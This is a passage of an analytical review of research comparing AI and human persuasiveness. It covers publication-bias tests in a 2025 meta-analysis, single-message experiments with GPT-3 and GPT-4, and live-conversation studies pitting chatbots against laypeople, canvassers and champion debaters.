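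The regression provides evidence that this happened. Because its coefficients remove nearly all the differences between papers, the remaining variation is mostly between effects from the same paper, and it is less than a fifth of the original variance. Hölbling and colleagues interpret the drop in variance as a sign that context matters, but the same drop would appear if each paper had its own typical result, whatever the reason.

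The dependence matters more for the average when the paired effects are more similar. In the extreme case, where both effects from a paper have exactly the same true value, the standard error of the mean rises from 0.036 to about 0.046, and the confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.11. A t multiplier suited to seven papers would widen the interval further, to about −0.09 to 0.14. The average is still near zero and a large mean advantage is still unlikely, but the data would no longer show equivalence within 0.1.

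### Two tests for missing studies

Everything so far assumes that the pool is a fair sample of the experiments researchers have run. Publication bias, where results of one kind are less likely to be published, can make the average wrong however precise it looks. Related problems arise when researchers publish a study but leave out an outcome, or report only the most favorable of several analyses.

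The usual check for selective publication begins with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies should scatter widely at the bottom and large ones should cluster near the mean, forming a symmetrical upside-down funnel. Selective publication can make the funnel lopsided. An experiment with 150 people in each group needs a g of about 0.23 to reach significance, while one with 2,000 in each group needs only 0.06. If researchers publish only significant AI wins, the small studies in print will therefore show larger AI advantages than the large ones.

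Egger's test puts a number on the lopsidedness by fitting a line to the studies, with more weight on the precise ones:

effect = a + b × SE

If the slope b is zero, small and large studies show the same effect on average. If b is 1.5, a study with a standard error of 0.12 will tend to show an effect 0.135 higher than a study with a standard error of 0.03. Hölbling and colleagues found a significant slope (p = 0.018), with small studies tending to favour the AI.

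They also used trim-and-fill, a method that estimates how many studies are missing. It removes the most extreme studies from the crowded side of the funnel until the rest look symmetrical, and uses those that remain to estimate the centre. It then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side, and recalculates the average. Here it added no studies.

The results of Egger's test and trim-and-fill can both be correct, because the methods respond to different features of the data. Hölbling and colleagues report that the funnel plot was mostly symmetrical apart from one small study with a notably large positive effect. They attribute that effect to personalisation, which suggests it came from the condition where Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 information about its opponents. Egger's test uses the size of each effect, so one distant point among the small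 studies can tilt its regression line. Trim-and-fill ranks effects by their distance from the centre, and the furthest study gets the same rank however far out it is. A single outlier therefore seldom makes trim-and-fill add a study.

Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of publication bias is low and that the significant result from Egger's test probably reflects the small sample and the variation between studies. Their explanation of the test result is plausible, but their conclusion that the risk is low is not well supported, because the methods they used work poorly on a pool like this one. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011), in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, advise against such tests with fewer than ten studies, and note that substantial heterogeneity can raise the minimum well above ten. The tests usually have little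 power, so a clean result can't exclude bias, and low power also means that a larger share of significant results are false alarms. Both problems apply here, since the pool has only twelve effects from seven papers and an I² of 76 percent.

Cochrane warns reviewers not to equate funnel plot asymmetry with publication bias. Asymmetry can also arise when small studies test something different from large ones, and the small studies here clearly did. The three largest experiments, which have 72 percent of the participants, compared Claude with campaign advertisements or GPT-3 with real propaganda, while the two smallest compared GPT-4 with human debate opponents.

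Sterne and colleagues suggest judging how much such a pattern matters by comparing the random-effects average with one that weights studies only by their precision. A rough calculation from the fitted values in the table and the numbers of participants gives about 0.01 with random-effects weights and about −0.02 with precision weights. The small studies' tendency to favour AI therefore changes the average by only a few hundredths.

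Egger's test was also significant (p = 0.006) in the automated synthesis by Taherinezhad and colleagues, who describe the result as broadly comparable with the earlier one. The newer result adds little evidence because the two analyses share five papers, several of which the newer analysis counts more than once.

### When either side's win is publishable

In medicine, the likely direction of publication bias is usually clear, because researchers and drug companies want treatments to work. It is much less clear in research comparing AI and human persuasion. An experiment can make a striking paper if AI beats humans or if a much-hyped chatbot loses to ordinary people. Journals and newspapers may also want a finding that AI matches humans.

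Suppose AI and humans were equally persuasive in every setting, and researchers ran many experiments with 150 people in each group but published only the significant results. Every published g would be above 0.23 or below −0.23, in roughly equal numbers. The average would be close to zero and the funnel plot would be symmetrical, so neither Egger's test nor trim-and-fill would be likely to detect a problem. Heterogeneity would appear very high even though the true effects did not vary. Sterne and colleagues describe this possibility in general terms, for fields where published results point in both directions and unpublished results show no clear direction.

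Selection of this kind would leave the 2025 average roughly right but make the prediction interval too wide. Selection in favour of AI wins would make the average too high, and selection in favour of human wins would make it too low. It isn't possible to tell from the 12 effects which of these happened, if any did.

### How large the bias can be

Research on nudges gives a sense of scale, because unpublished results are available in that field. Nudges are light-touch attempts to change behaviour, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) collected 26 nudge trials from academic journals and 126 from two American "nudge units", teams that test such methods for federal and local government. The units had kept records of every trial they ran, including the failures, so selective publication did not affect those 126 trials.

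The average nudge raised take-up of a service or behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in journals and by 1.4 points in the government trials. The journal trials were also much smaller, with a median of 484 people in each treatment group, compared with 10,006 in the government trials.

DellaVigna and Linos used a selection model to estimate how much publication bias contributed. Unlike trim-and-fill, this kind of model directly describes how a result's significance affects its chance of publication. They found more than four times as many journal trials just above the usual significance threshold as in a band of equal width just below it. From patterns like this, the model estimates how likely insignificant results are to be published, then gives more weight to the few that were. They estimated that a trial without any significant result had only about a 10 percent chance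 of being written up and published. Correcting for this reduced the journal average to 3.2 points, though with a standard error of 1.9.

In their 2020 draft, DellaVigna and Linos concluded that publication bias and low statistical power could account for the whole gap. In the version published in 2022, they attribute about 70 percent of it to selective publication made worse by low power, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, the journal trials used more face-to-face contact, while the government trials relied more on letters and emails. Because the government trials did not repeat the published ones, the exact split depends on the model.

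The two averages correspond to a g of roughly 0.23 in the journals and 0.05 in government when converted from odds ratios by the method that Deeks and colleagues describe. Seventy percent of the gap is about 0.12. A bias of that size in one direction would be larger than the ±0.07 margin of error around the AI-human average and could hide a modest advantage for either AI or humans.

The persuasion experiments have low power, which made publication bias worse in the nudge literature. The median experiment in the pool has about 650 participants, enough to detect a g of 0.22 four times out of five, but that effect is about ten times the pooled average. The comparison with nudges probably overstates the risk of bias, because publication favoured one direction of result for nudges and may not for AI persuasion. A selection model for AI persuasion would need separate publication probabilities for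 AI wins, human wins and ties, and 12 effects are far too few to estimate them.

### Studies that the pool is known to lack

Hölbling and colleagues dropped four papers for missing statistics. Including them would have brought the pool to 11. The statistics may be missing for reasons unrelated to the results, since researchers often report only a regression table or a graph. But researchers also tend to describe results in less detail when they find them uninteresting, which is one of the reporting biases that Sterne and colleagues list.

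The loss of four papers out of 11 could have changed whether the pooled average was statistically significant. If each had contributed one effect of typical precision, and the four effects had averaged 0.18 (about the size of the AI's lead over elite debaters), the pooled average would have been 0.06 and statistically significant. If each had contributed two effects, an average of 0.11 across them would have been enough for significance. Missing results in favour of humans could have moved the pooled average just as far the other way. The headline finding of "no significant difference" is therefore less secure than the finding that the average difference is small.

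The search's rule about titles may also exclude some kinds of studies more than others. Researchers who find a large effect might be more likely to put persuasion in the title, while those who find little might emphasise the topic instead. Sehgal and colleagues' paper, which had an unfavourable result for chatbots, fits this pattern, but one case can't establish it.

Tests inside AI companies are harder to account for. OpenAI's 2023 framework graded models on persuasion, so at least one company had reason to measure it. A search of five research databases can't find results that a company keeps private or releases only on its own website. Companies have mixed incentives, because a model that out-persuades people may attract regulators, while one that doesn't may look weak. The nudge units' records listed all their trials, but no register lists all the tests inside AI companies. Companies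 have access to models before the public does, so the missing tests probably involve more capable models than the published tests from the same period.

### The case for strict inclusion

Hölbling and colleagues say their meta-analysis is limited by its small number of studies, mix of outcomes, unreviewed papers and mostly American samples from online panels. But they defend the small number of studies as a deliberate choice. They argue that including only direct comparisons between AI and human persuaders let them isolate the persuasiveness of the language models from differences due to software design or other confounding factors.

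This is a good argument for requiring a human comparator. Without that requirement, the automated synthesis probably counted an AI's lead over a neutral text as a lead over people. Seven relevant papers are more informative than 30 that are mostly about another question.

However, the criteria do not isolate the effect of the language model. Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot that could answer questions with an advertisement that could not, so their result combines the effect of the AI with the effect of conversation. In one of Salvi and colleagues' conditions, GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, and its lead there may depend on that information as much as on the model. Both papers satisfy the criteria, and they supply four of the 12 effects. Strict criteria also don't justify losing papers for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the four with missing statistics and any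 that the search missed because of their titles.

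## Experiments with single written messages

Seven of the 12 effects that Hölbling and colleagues pooled come from experiments in which people read one written text and then answered questions. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the AI texts. OpenAI had released all three by early 2023, so these results reflect what old models could do. They still help explain the pooled average, because "as persuasive as a human" meant something different in each paper, depending on who wrote the human text, how much people had improved the AI's text, and what the researchers asked readers afterwards.

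### Who wrote the human text

Bai and colleagues compared messages written by AI with messages written by ordinary people. In late 2022 they used the survey site Prolific to recruit people who already supported a public smoking ban or an assault weapons ban, and collected 50 messages in favour of each policy. The most persuasive writer would win $100. From the same instructions, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages about smoking and GPT-3.5 wrote 50 about weapons. Each reader rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading one message.

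Compared with a neutral text, the AI's messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For the weapons ban, the gains were 1.8 and 2.4 points. The AI-human difference was 0.3 points for smoking (95 percent confidence interval −1.6 to 2.1) and −0.5 points for weapons (−1.7 to 0.7). The scale had a standard deviation of 27 points, so both intervals lie within 0.1 standard deviations of zero and meet the standard for equivalence used earlier. But the messages moved readers so little that this standard is easy to meet. If the AI's true deficit on the weapons ban were 1.7 points, which the interval allows, the deficit would equal nearly three quarters of the human messages' effect. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that political consultants or other experts might have written more persuasive messages than the AI did.

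Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had linked to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. In December 2021 they tested the articles on 8,221 Americans. Among people who had not read an article on a topic, 24.4 percent agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original article and 43.5 percent of those who read one by GPT-3.

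These effects are far larger than the ones Bai and colleagues found, probably because of the topics. One of the articles claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US-Mexico border wall. Few readers are likely to have had a firm opinion about that, whereas most Americans have one about guns. The propagandists' articles also contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 52.4 percent of readers thought they were well written.

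*Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the most professional comparator, the CDC. It compared ten messages about COVID-19 vaccination from the agency's communication toolkit and social media posts with ten written by GPT-3. Each of the 852 participants read one message. They rated GPT-3's messages as more effective and better argued, and had more positive attitudes to vaccination after reading them, although the researchers had expected the CDC's messages to do better. However, the CDC did not write its posts to be compared on persuasiveness. One of them begins by explaining that people are fully vaccinated two weeks after their last dose, which is useful information but offers little argument for vaccination.

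Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, compared stories by GPT-4 with stories people had created for social science research and health campaigns. Across three experiments, the AI's stories were often about as persuasive as the human ones. The two effects from this paper in the pooled data average −0.05, slightly favoring the human stories.

### How much people improved the AI's text

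GPT-3 often wrote unusable messages. When Karinshak and colleagues asked it to promote COVID-19 vaccination, it sometimes praised the flu shot instead, and once it described a nonexistent nasal spray called the "CAIV-19 vaccine". Of the 92 messages they evaluated, only 22 were accurate, relevant and persuasive in intent without any editing. The researchers then chose ten usable messages to represent GPT-3's best work. They did not screen the CDC's messages this way because they assumed the quality was consistent. GPT-3's lead over the CDC was therefore achieved with human screening that rejected about three quarters of its messages.

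Goldstein and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of help. The table shows the percentage of readers who agreed with the main claim after different amounts of human work, compared with 47.4 percent for the original propaganda. The last column converts each gap into a standardised AI-human difference using the odds ratio method described earlier.

| GPT-3's articles | Human work | Readers who agreed | AI-human difference |
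|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 articles | Discarding texts of the wrong length | 43.5% | −0.09 |
| 16 of the 18 | Also removing two that missed the intended claim | 45.6% | −0.04 |
| Articles from edited prompts | Stating the claim clearly and correcting the example articles | 46.4% | −0.02 |
| Best article on each topic, edited prompts | Also keeping the most persuasive of three | 52.7% | 0.12 |

The same model goes from a small deficit to a small lead, and the difference is greater than the full width of the confidence interval around the 2025 average. The final figure is probably too high, though. The researchers picked the best articles using the same readers' answers that produced the figure, so some articles will have come out on top by luck. A propagandist would also have to test the articles before knowing which ones to publish. And since there was only one original article per topic,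 the human-written articles could not be selected in the same way.

Selection by ordinary people seems to help less. For each policy, Bai and colleagues had 300 people read five AI messages and choose the one they thought would be most persuasive. The chosen messages raised support by 5.0 points for the smoking ban and 2.4 for the weapons ban. Across both policies, they raised support by 0.9 points more than unselected messages did, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 1.9.

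People can also contribute before the AI writes anything. Chu and Liu explain in an article for The Conversation that they prompted ChatGPT with descriptions from published studies, so researchers had already decided what the stories should be about and the AI only had to tell them well.

### Ratings of a message and changes in the reader

Perceived effectiveness, a rating of how persuasive a message seems, is quick to measure but poorly predicts which of two messages works better.

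The best evidence on whether perceived persuasiveness predicts actual persuasiveness comes from a 2018 review by Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher. He gathered 151 comparisons between pairs of messages that had been measured on both. The message people rated as more persuasive actually persuaded more in only 58 percent of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and even at the top of that range, the ratings would be wrong about a third of the time.

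Supporters of these ratings can cite *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007), a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude. But that correlation is across readers, and the question here is about differences between messages. In Karinshak and colleagues' data, vaccinated readers rated the messages' effectiveness at about 3.8 out of 5 on average, while unvaccinated readers rated it at about 2.9. Vaccinated readers also had much more positive attitudes to vaccination. People who rate the messages highly will therefore tend to have positive attitudes, but mostly because they liked vaccines to begin with. This pattern would appear even if every message were equally persuasive, or if the lower-rated messages worked better.

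Two of the 12 pooled effects use ratings of perceived effectiveness, and both come from Karinshak and colleagues. Karinshak and colleagues also measured attitudes to vaccination, so using these ratings departs from Hölbling and colleagues' rule of using them only as a last resort.

Using attitudes instead of perceived effectiveness would have raised the pooled average by about 0.01 at most. In the 852-person experiment, GPT-3's lead over the CDC was about 0.11 standard deviations in perceived effectiveness and 0.17 in attitude, based on the published means and allowing for vaccination status. In a second experiment, the leads were about 0.20 and 0.23.

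In other experiments, ratings have exaggerated the AI's advantage. Hayes and Meader (2026), in *Leading and Misleading*, gave AI and human authors the same prompt and found that the AI did better on every measure, but by less on attitude and behaviour change than on message quality. Ratings can therefore understate or exaggerate the AI's advantage, so analysts can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

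Averaging attitudes and intentions together is less of a problem. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which covers 317 studies, reports that messages' relative effectiveness is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

Xia, Song and Zhu (2025), in *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, relied on ratings alone to compare messages promoting vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. They asked 60 university students in China a single question about how persuasive each message was. The messages covered 17 themes, such as side effects and convenience. GPT-4's message scored higher on ten themes and the human message on seven. The difference was statistically significant in favour of GPT-4 on four themes and in favour of the human on one, though with 17 separate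 tests about one significant result would be expected by chance.

Xia and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can write persuasive messages that influence attitudes to vaccines, but they did not measure attitudes. They acknowledge that one question may not be enough. They do not say who wrote the human messages, so readers cannot tell what standard GPT-4 matched. The study is not in the 2025 pool and would have been ineligible because the same students rated both the GPT-4 and the human messages.

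### The real author and the named author

The real author of a message and the author named on its label can affect persuasion in opposite directions, so an experiment that changes both at once may find no difference even when each matters.

In their last experiment, with 1,496 participants, Karinshak and colleagues varied the message's author and its label separately. Each person read a message by GPT-3 or the CDC. The message was labelled as coming from AI, the CDC or a doctor, or had no label. The table shows the average rating for perceived effectiveness, out of 5.

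| Real author | No label | "CDC" | "Doctor" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| GPT-3 | 3.61 | 3.50 | 3.47 | 3.28 |

GPT-3's messages scored 0.19 higher than the CDC's without labels, but the CDC's scored 0.31 higher when the same messages were truthfully labelled. The sample size listed in the 2025 meta-analysis matches the comparison without labels, so the pooled effect reflects the writing and not the reputation of the source. Readers thought less of a message when they believed an AI had written it, but the labels had no clear effect on their attitudes to vaccination.

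Chu and Liu also found that readers argued less against ChatGPT's stories than against the human stories in two of the three experiments, and about as much in the other. But when the researchers labelled a story as AI-written, readers argued against it more and became less absorbed in it, regardless of who had actually written it.

More recent experiments suggest that labels affect trust more reliably than persuasion. Chang and colleagues found this pattern among smokers. Bai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, which found, according to its title, that labelling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects. Long found in *Disclosure Dilemma* that revealing the use of AI late damaged a health source's credibility more than revealing it at the start, but that people learned less from the messages when they knew from the start.

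Most readers assume that a person wrote a text if it has no label. Bai and colleagues asked readers of their weapons messages who had probably written them, and about 94 percent of those who had read an AI message chose some kind of human. Readers still noticed differences in style. They rated the AI messages' authors as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human authors as better at telling vivid stories. The AI and human messages were therefore about equally persuasive but persuaded in different ways, and this result applies to an AI that readers mistake for a person.

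Believing they are talking to an AI may even make people easier to persuade in conversation. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's original view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

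Tomaino attributes the effect to people seeing little point in trying to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many thought that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed. Chu and Liu's finding that an AI label increases counterarguing can be reconciled with this, because a reader who doubts a story is only protecting their own view, while someone in a conversation may also want to persuade the other side. That second motive disappears if they think the other side can't be persuaded. The effect may be weaker on a subject like gun control, where people have more reason to defend their position whoever they are talking to.

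A language model wrote every reply in Tomaino's experiments, so they cannot show whether AI argues better than people do. They do show that an AI could outperform an equally skilled human simply because people know it is an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell the people being persuaded who their partner was, so in their experiments this advantage could arise only among those who guessed it was an AI.

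### What a single message leaves out

Single-message experiments are a good test of writing because everyone reads a text of similar length under the same conditions. If readers of the AI's texts end up with different opinions on average, the texts must have caused the difference. But these experiments don't measure differences in skill between persuaders well, because one message seldom changes opinions much. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of choices such as whether to tell a story or to present both sides of an argument, and found that on average these choices had only a small effect on persuasiveness. If the form of a message matters so little, a good writer and a mediocre one may get similar results, and a gap near zero between AI and humans is not surprising.

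A persuader who writes a single message also has to use the same arguments on everyone. In an exploratory analysis, Bai and colleagues found that the AI's messages worked better on people who already leaned towards the policy. Someone who started at 80 out of 100 moved about 3 points further than someone who started at 20, a difference larger than the average effect of the weapons messages. The human messages showed no such pattern. A chatbot could ask opponents what they objected to and answer them, but the writer of a single message has to guess their objections in advance and cannot respond if a reader has a good reply.

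Researchers also make sure that participants read the messages, whether an AI or a human wrote them. Goldstein and colleagues excluded people who finished the survey in under three minutes, Karinshak and colleagues excluded those who took less than one minute, and Bai and colleagues excluded those who failed an attention check. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a dull message or stop halfway through, so a writer who is better at holding attention would have an advantage that these experiments remove.

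These experiments also remove AI's advantage of writing quickly and cheaply. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a propagandist could use AI to publish many versions of the same story. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a state-backed disinformation campaign, reports that AI tools helped a propaganda website publish more articles on a wider range of subjects. Even if each article were only as persuasive as a human one, the campaign could persuade more people in total, provided people read the additional articles.

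## Experiments with live conversation, from lay opponents to experts

The other five of the 12 effects in the 2025 meta-analysis come from experiments with live chatbots. These experiments compared chatbots with fellow survey participants, amateurs with a cash incentive and speakers in short videos, so no chatbot was tested against a skilled human in conversation. Experiments from 2026 made that comparison, and AI was more persuasive by several percentage points.

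### Strangers in a ten-minute debate

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant faced either GPT-4 or another participant, and software assigned the sides at random. Debaters had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers counted movement towards the opponent's side as persuasion. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

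With this personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 percent compared with an ordinary human opponent (95 percent confidence interval 26 to 161). Without it, the increase was 22 percent, but the interval of −16 to 77 is consistent with either a human lead or a large AI lead. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it. Converted from odds ratios to standardized mean differences, GPT-4's two leads are about 0.33 and 0.11. Their average is 0.22, the same value the 2025 regression gives for this paper.

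The published article originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) after correcting a calculation error, which changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal information beat these opponents, but it doesn't establish that the information was the reason. Hölbling and colleagues had attributed the outlier in their funnel plot to personalisation, and that explanation is now weaker.

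A tie in this experiment is also hard to interpret, because participants had to argue for one side while reading arguments for the other, and arguing for a position can strengthen belief in it. On average, people moved towards their own assigned side in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal information. So when GPT-4 without that information matched the human opponents, neither was persuading participants on average.

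The human opponents were not especially strong either. They received a flat fee, debated only once and often had to defend a view they didn't hold, although Salvi and colleagues found no sign that defending such a view mattered. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, while the humans wrote more.

### A quiz that paid both sides

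*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) is the current version of the quiz study by Schoenegger and colleagues. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each, covering trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. A human or AI persuader chatted with them about each question and argued for one of the answers, which was wrong half of the time, at random. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their chat partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

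People chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. This lead of 7.6 percentage points understates Claude's advantage. The persuaders argued for right and wrong answers equally often, so someone who ignored them would still agree with them about half the time. Relative to that 50 percent baseline, the humans shifted about 10 percent of answers and Claude about 17.5 percent.

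Dividing Claude's lead by the standard deviation of people's compliance rates gives a g of 0.38. Treating each answer as a separate yes-or-no outcome gives about 0.18, because single answers vary more than averages of ten. Both values clearly favour the AI, which strengthens the suspicion that the 2025 meta-analysis miscoded this experiment.

Claude's lead also depended on the length of the quiz. It began at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, while the human persuaders' effectiveness stayed the same. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed it 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Human persuaders showed no such drop. Liu and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, but it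 suggests that Claude's lead would have been larger in a three-question quiz and might have disappeared in a thirty-question one.

A second experiment tested DeepSeek v3, which was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent for humans on the same types of question. The human figure came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than humans when arguing for wrong answers.

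### Chatbots against campaign videos

The largest experiments in the 2025 pool, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), compared chatbot conversations with video. The researchers first tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could persuade Americans that undocumented immigrants should qualify for reduced tuition at state colleges. They compared it with a three-minute video in which a teacher described students who could not afford college. They chose this video because it had worked unusually well in earlier research. The chatbot and the video each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, compared with an unrelated video.

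Only the second experiment used actual campaign advertisements, which lasted 30 to 60 seconds. It covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the chatbot. The advertisements outperformed the chatbot by 0.06 points on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant difference. The share of people who ended up supporting the advocated position was almost identical for both.

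In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues also had the chatbot introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others. This made no difference to attitudes immediately afterwards, but in Tomaino's experiments people changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. The political topic may explain why the results differed, or some participants may not have believed a chatbot that claimed to be human.

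Three of the same researchers later repeated the comparison with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Across two experiments with 19,145 participants, they tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the advocate's video. All four models in that comparison did better than the video, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of them and Grok 4 the least.

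That is the only randomised comparison with human material among the 19,145 participants. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage advertisement with a blank page, so the team used an estimate of the advertisement's effect from the 2025 experiment. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. The advertisement's was 9.7 points as first measured, or 5.9 after an adjustment for differences between the two samples. The second experiment, which introduced Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had no human comparison.

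The immigration results from 2025 and 2026 are still useful to compare because the researchers asked about the same policy on the same survey site. The human video's effect was about 13 points both times, while the chatbots' effect rose from about 13 to 20. Better models are one possible cause. But the researchers also changed the instructions, which in 2025 had stressed listening, rapport and simple language, and the typical chatbot wrote 614 words per conversation, up from 258. The experiments can't show how much of the increase came from each change.

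### From laypeople to champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues compared human and AI persuaders in typed conversations. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and instructed the models to persuade by supplying information. The table shows how far each group of humans moved persuadees on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

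| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation and incentives | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | No preparation; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | About 13 conversations in a tournament; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice; £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
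| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight paid hours of research; five practice conversations; prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The selected laypeople were the best performers among 1,154 survey workers, who held 9,475 conversations over four elimination rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Both groups earned a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI.

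Skill matters in this task. Elite debaters moved people 3.6 points further than random laypeople did, but the AI's lead over the debaters was larger than that. If the AI had been compared only with lay crowd workers, its lead would have been nearly twice as large as its lead over the debaters.

The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did no better than the selected laypeople. They worked for a fundraising firm, so arguing about policy in typed messages was unlike their usual work. In a separate test, they raised money for a charity they knew, and the AI outperformed them there too. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians remain untested.

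Dropouts are unlikely to explain the AI's lead. In the first two studies, people who talked to a human were slightly more likely to leave before giving a final rating, but the AI still led under the least favourable assumptions about the people who left.

None of the 318 individual estimates exceeded the AI's, but this finding needs careful interpretation. The highest was 9.9 points, for a debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The statistical model pulled individual estimates strongly towards their group averages because it put the standard deviation of true persuasiveness within groups at only about 0.7 points. With so little spread, an individual estimate of 13.9 would have been very surprising.

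When Hackenburg and colleagues removed the pull, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have been significantly higher by chance. The spread within groups is uncertain, though, because each debater held only about 18 conversations. By a rough calculation, the data could not reliably distinguish a spread of 2 points among the debaters from no spread. Even with that spread, only about one debater in a hundred would match the AI.

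### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In their second study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both ends. They invited the debaters back and gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in a past conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

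The coached debaters wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. In this analysis, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after. (The table's figure of 4.6 is lower than 6.0 because it uses the AI's average across three studies, while this analysis uses its result in each study separately.) Eight hours of coaching may have helped a little, but even a gain of 2.5 points, the top of the interval, would close less than half of the original gap.

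The other approach was to slow the AI down. In the first study, the debaters had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per message, while the AI had averaged 294 words with almost no delay. The researchers instructed some of the AI persuaders to write about as much as the debaters had, and used software to delay each reply by about 92 seconds.

The slowed AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). If the attitude scale has a standard deviation of 27 points, the whole interval lies within 0.1 standard deviations of zero, which is strong evidence that the two were about equally persuasive. The AI without limits was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed AI.

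The coached debaters were the strongest human group in the experiments, and they tied with the slowed AI only after training against the AI. Judging by that tie, the slowed AI's effect was about 9.7 points relative to a neutral chat, which is 5 points more than random laypeople achieved and nearly 3 more than canvassers did. These comparisons are rough because the groups took part in different studies, but they suggest that the AI would still beat most people at human speed.

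Even with the limits, the slowed AI had longer conversations than the coached debaters, averaging 6.4 turns to their 4.7. Multiplying turns by words per message gives about 350 words per conversation for the slowed AI and 280 for the debaters. The AI without limits wrote roughly 1,900.

### How far the number of claims explains the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the AI is more persuasive because it fits more factual claims into a conversation. They used an automated system to count the checkable claims in each persuader's messages, then compared 13 conditions covering different models and human groups. The average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone and among the AI conditions alone.

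Three further findings support this account. The limits on speed and length cut the AI's claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. They also made persuadees' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fall by about 12 points each, while ratings of feeling understood fell by only 7. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

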